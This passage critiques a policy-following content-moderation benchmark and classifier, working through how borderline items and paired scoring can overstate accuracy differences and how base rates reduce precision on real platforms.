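PolicyShiftBench uses borderline items because a model can get clear cases right without reading the policy. This is sensible for testing whether a model follows the policy, but it exaggerates the difference an operator would see in overall accuracy. Suppose 5% of a platform's posts are borderline, and two classifiers are equally good on the rest. If one gets 90% of the borderline posts right and the other 40%, their overall accuracies differ by only 2.5 points. On a platform with a million posts a day, the weaker classifier would still make 25,000 more wrong decisions daily.

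The most serious objection is that a high pair score shows that a model responds to the policy text, not that it is accurate on everyday content. *PolicyShiftGuard* partly answers this with results from UnsafeBench, an outside set of images, where PolicyShiftGuard-7B has an F1 of 64.1, compared with 41.7 for its base model. But UnsafeBench has no explicit policy, so its labels may not match the policy a tester puts in the prompt.

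Pair scores also give equal weight to permitted and prohibited items, while most real posts are permitted. A model that correctly labels 90% of each would have a pair score of about 81%, higher than any model in the PolicyShiftBench table. With the same accuracy on a platform where 10 posts in 1,000 break the rules, it would catch nine of them and wrongly flag 99 others, for a precision of about 8%. Precision in practice should be higher, because most permitted posts are much easier to classify than those in a paired test, but measuring how much higher requires a random sample of the platform's own posts.
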